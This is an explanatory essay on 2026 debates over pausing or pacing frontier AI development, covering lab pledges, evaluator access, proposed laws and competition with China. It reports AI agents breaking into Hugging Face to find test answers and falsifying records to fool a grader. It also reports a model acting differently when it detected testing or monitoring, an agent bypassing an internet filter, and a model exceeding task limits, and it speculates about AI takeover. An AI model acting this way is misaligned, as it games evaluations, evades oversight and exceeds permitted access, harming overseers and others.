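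According to his host's summary, Christiano thinks that current training teaches models to seek high scores, and that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, many copies of the model began to communicate through a shared store of software. Together they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, expecting to find the test answers there. They then altered records of their actions to fool the automatic grader.

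The agents tried to take over only what would help them get a better score. Christiano thinks a takeover could follow a similar course if more capable agents came to treat people as an obstacle. Mowshowitz agrees, but suspects many people would doubt the step from a company losing control of its test to humanity being unable to recover. An agent might stop once it had its high score.

Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of losing control within that year nearer to 10% than 1%. He bases these estimates partly on mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks AI research might speed up in the same way, although it is messier and needs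 more compute.

In the lecture, Christiano says "we may need to slow down or stop development along the current trajectory". His host and Mowshowitz both put it more strongly. The host reports that Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to slow down more sharply later. Mowshowitz describes a pause in improving the leading models' algorithms until security and safety methods are ready. In either case, the risk of theft makes it better to stop before a company has the dangerous model.

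### Promises tied to a forecast or a test

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

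OpenAI kept the Charter when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and it has never announced that a rival has met the condition. Some current forecasts come close to meeting it. Members of Kokotajlo's group give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, which would probably satisfy OpenAI's definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the odds for the next two years far below even.

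But the clause requires a single project to have even odds of building AGI. If there is a 70% chance that somebody builds AGI by December 2028, and Anthropic accounts for half of that chance, Anthropic's own chance is 35%. OpenAI also decides which rivals are value-aligned, and if it believes it is ahead, it won't judge any rival likely to get there first. So the world could reach AGI in two years, as the boldest forecasters expect, without OpenAI ever having to keep its promise.

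In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training stronger models if tests showed that its existing models had become more capable than its safeguards could handle. The policy modelled its levels of danger on the safety levels of biological laboratories. One advantage of tying the promise to tests instead of a date was that people didn't need to agree on when AGI would arrive.

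In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors were rushing ahead. His argument is a reasonable use of the "anyway" argument, but the change removes the promise in a close race, when the race model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most danger. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

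By June Anthropic supported a joint pause, on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agree to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). A company loses nothing by making such an offer until the others accept, so the offer is only weak evidence that the company wants to stop. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Conditional offers can still be useful, because if five companies each promise to stop when the other four do, they only need a way to check that everyone has stopped.

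### What the companies did in 2026

In the summer, 1,224 employees of the leading companies asked for such a way to check. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the speed of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for the means to slow down later and doesn't call for a slowdown now, so people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger is.

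OpenAI then slowed down by itself for a few weeks. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, because it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was dangerously good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls the decision admirable but reports that safety testers later found that Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security but didn't settle whether Astra would behave well when nobody was monitoring it.

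Days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to coordinate a slowdown and strengthen their oversight, according to TechRadar's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*. On 12 September Amodei made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

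He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then agree on limits with other companies in democratic countries. He also proposed that governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Musk and Hassabis supported the essay.

OpenAI had another reason to stop on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. But by early December, at most about two months after the planned release, Mowshowitz was reviewing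 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as OpenAI's newest model.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted better protection against theft and a better-behaved model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

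StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as replying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it has given up half its lead by pausing for six weeks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November. A company that had just sold shares might find it easier to risk a delay, or might want to look responsible, but the delay sets it back in either case.

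Evaluators have less access than Amodei first promised. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both companies now let some evaluators in, but neither shows them everything an employee can see, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR's October report on Anthropic illustrates the problem, since most of its best evidence was removed. The American Conservative adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to report something that embarrasses its client.

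### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei also wants laws because he doesn't expect every company to volunteer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his most unusual proposal, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Such a wait would slow progress most when progress is fastest. If a company needs six months to develop each new model, a 90-day wait extends that to nine months. If AI could develop its own successor in 30 days, the same wait would extend that to four months, cutting the number of new models from twelve a year to three. But the wait limits only how often a company can develop a new model, so each model could still improve on the last by any amount. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from becoming dramatically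 faster than it is today.

OpenAI has suggested a measure, perplexity, that might help with the size of the steps, and has published it for its basic models over time. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so Chinchilla's 14.4% corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9 and the larger model's 16.3% to about 6.1. Regulators could in principle limit how far perplexity may fall in a year. Such a limit would not cover improvements from reinforcement learning or better note-keeping, which account for a lot of recent progress.

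Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more technical objection to Amodei's approach. They argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could give unsafe development official endorsement.

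Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that only the first reason depends on what other countries do, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei answered no, the race with China would not be his real reason.

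Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI thinks Anthropic's lobbying is more informative than its essays. He says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that states should be free to set stricter rules and that passing his proposals will be one of his priorities. The new Congress will give Anthropic plenty of chances to support strong laws. Bullock still expects the company to resist them, but says he would love to be wrong.

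### The case against slowing down

President Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. This fits the low-danger column of the table, where each country should race whatever the other does. Trump's opinion matters more than most because he can veto a law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. After November's elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so to override they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

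Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that constant talk of catastrophe scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. In June 2025 he complained that Amodei seemed to think AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, and said that developers should work in the open, where others can check them. Openness would help evaluators. More investment has a drawback, because it pays for stronger models as well as safer ones, and Anthropic had to take researchers off work on stronger models to do more work on safety. Huang testified before Congress around the start of December but, according to reports that Mowshowitz cites, mostly answered that he didn't know or recall.

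Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, shows that companies sometimes stop without an agreement. But these pauses have lasted only weeks, and Rodriguez explains that longer ones are unlikely because each week a company holds back, its rivals can take customers, investors and researchers from it.

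Other critics suspect the leaders of wanting protection from competitors. The American Conservative argues that expensive rules would create a cartel, because only rich companies could afford to follow them. The Blaze recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam, and that the model now looks primitive. Both are good reasons to check a company's claims. But a rule can help Anthropic and also reduce a real danger. Lawmakers could exempt small companies by applying it only to the largest training runs. The GPT-2 warning was about how people might misuse a model, whereas the Hugging Face break-in has already happened.

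The most common objection to slowing down is competition with China. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-year pause in the United States alone would probably give China the lead. He wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking an agreement with it. China's state-run Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. It will be hard to persuade China that the danger is real while also trying to keep it behind.

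Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, so the United States could use some of it to slow down. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. If it is, racing ahead doesn't preserve much of a lead, because China soon gets each American advance too. A delay spent on security, like Anthropic's six weeks, could then leave the United States further ahead than if it had kept going.

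Some people also worry that a pause would create the compute overhang that Altman warned of in 2023. If the compute available for training grows fourfold each year, and companies stop training larger models for two years while chipmakers carry on, the first new model could use 16 times as much compute as the last one. Researchers would have had no models in between from which to learn what was coming. But that model would arrive no earlier than it would have without the pause, and researchers would have had two more years to prepare for it. Companies could avoid the jump by growing their models in smaller steps when they resumed, and a treaty could require them to.

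A pause would also delay cures and other benefits, and Bostrom's model measures the harm from that delay. Amodei feels this strongly because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models during a pause, and she thinks these alone could transform science and medicine. Whether they would be enough depends on the disease, and nobody can say in advance which cures need a stronger model.

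### Less time to arrange a pause

Expecting AGI in 2027 rather than 2060 leaves no time to support safety research and wait, so a pause becomes more urgent. Kokotajlo's group drew this conclusion in the update that moved its forecasts earlier. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the group calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

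The same forecasts leave very little time to arrange a joint pause. Anthropic's loose model for one is the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1981 and signed in 1987. Inspectors could count missiles, but an agreement on AI would also have to cover improvements in algorithms, which can fit on a memory stick. If such an agreement also took six years, it would come into force around the end of 2032, about five years after Kokotajlo's group expects AI systems to outperform human researchers.

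Faster progress also means that a developer has more to lose by stopping alone. If AI improves twice as fast as it used to, a company that pauses for six weeks falls as far behind as it once would have in three months. And the closer AGI seems, the more a company or country thinks it stands to gain by continuing.

An agreement among a few American companies could be much quicker. Alberto observes that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier, and the chief executives of both say they want to slow down. One obstacle is that competition authorities may object when rivals agree to hold back their products. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to reduce that risk, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need the government's support. They may not get it under Trump, though a court or regulator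 might tolerate a narrow agreement on security more readily than one on release dates.

The case for preparing for a pause doesn't depend on whose forecast is right. If governments develop ways to verify a pause and AGI is still 20 years away, they will have spent some money too early. If they wait until everyone agrees that AGI is close, they may have to negotiate, build and test those methods within a few months, while the companies' AI researchers work on the next model.
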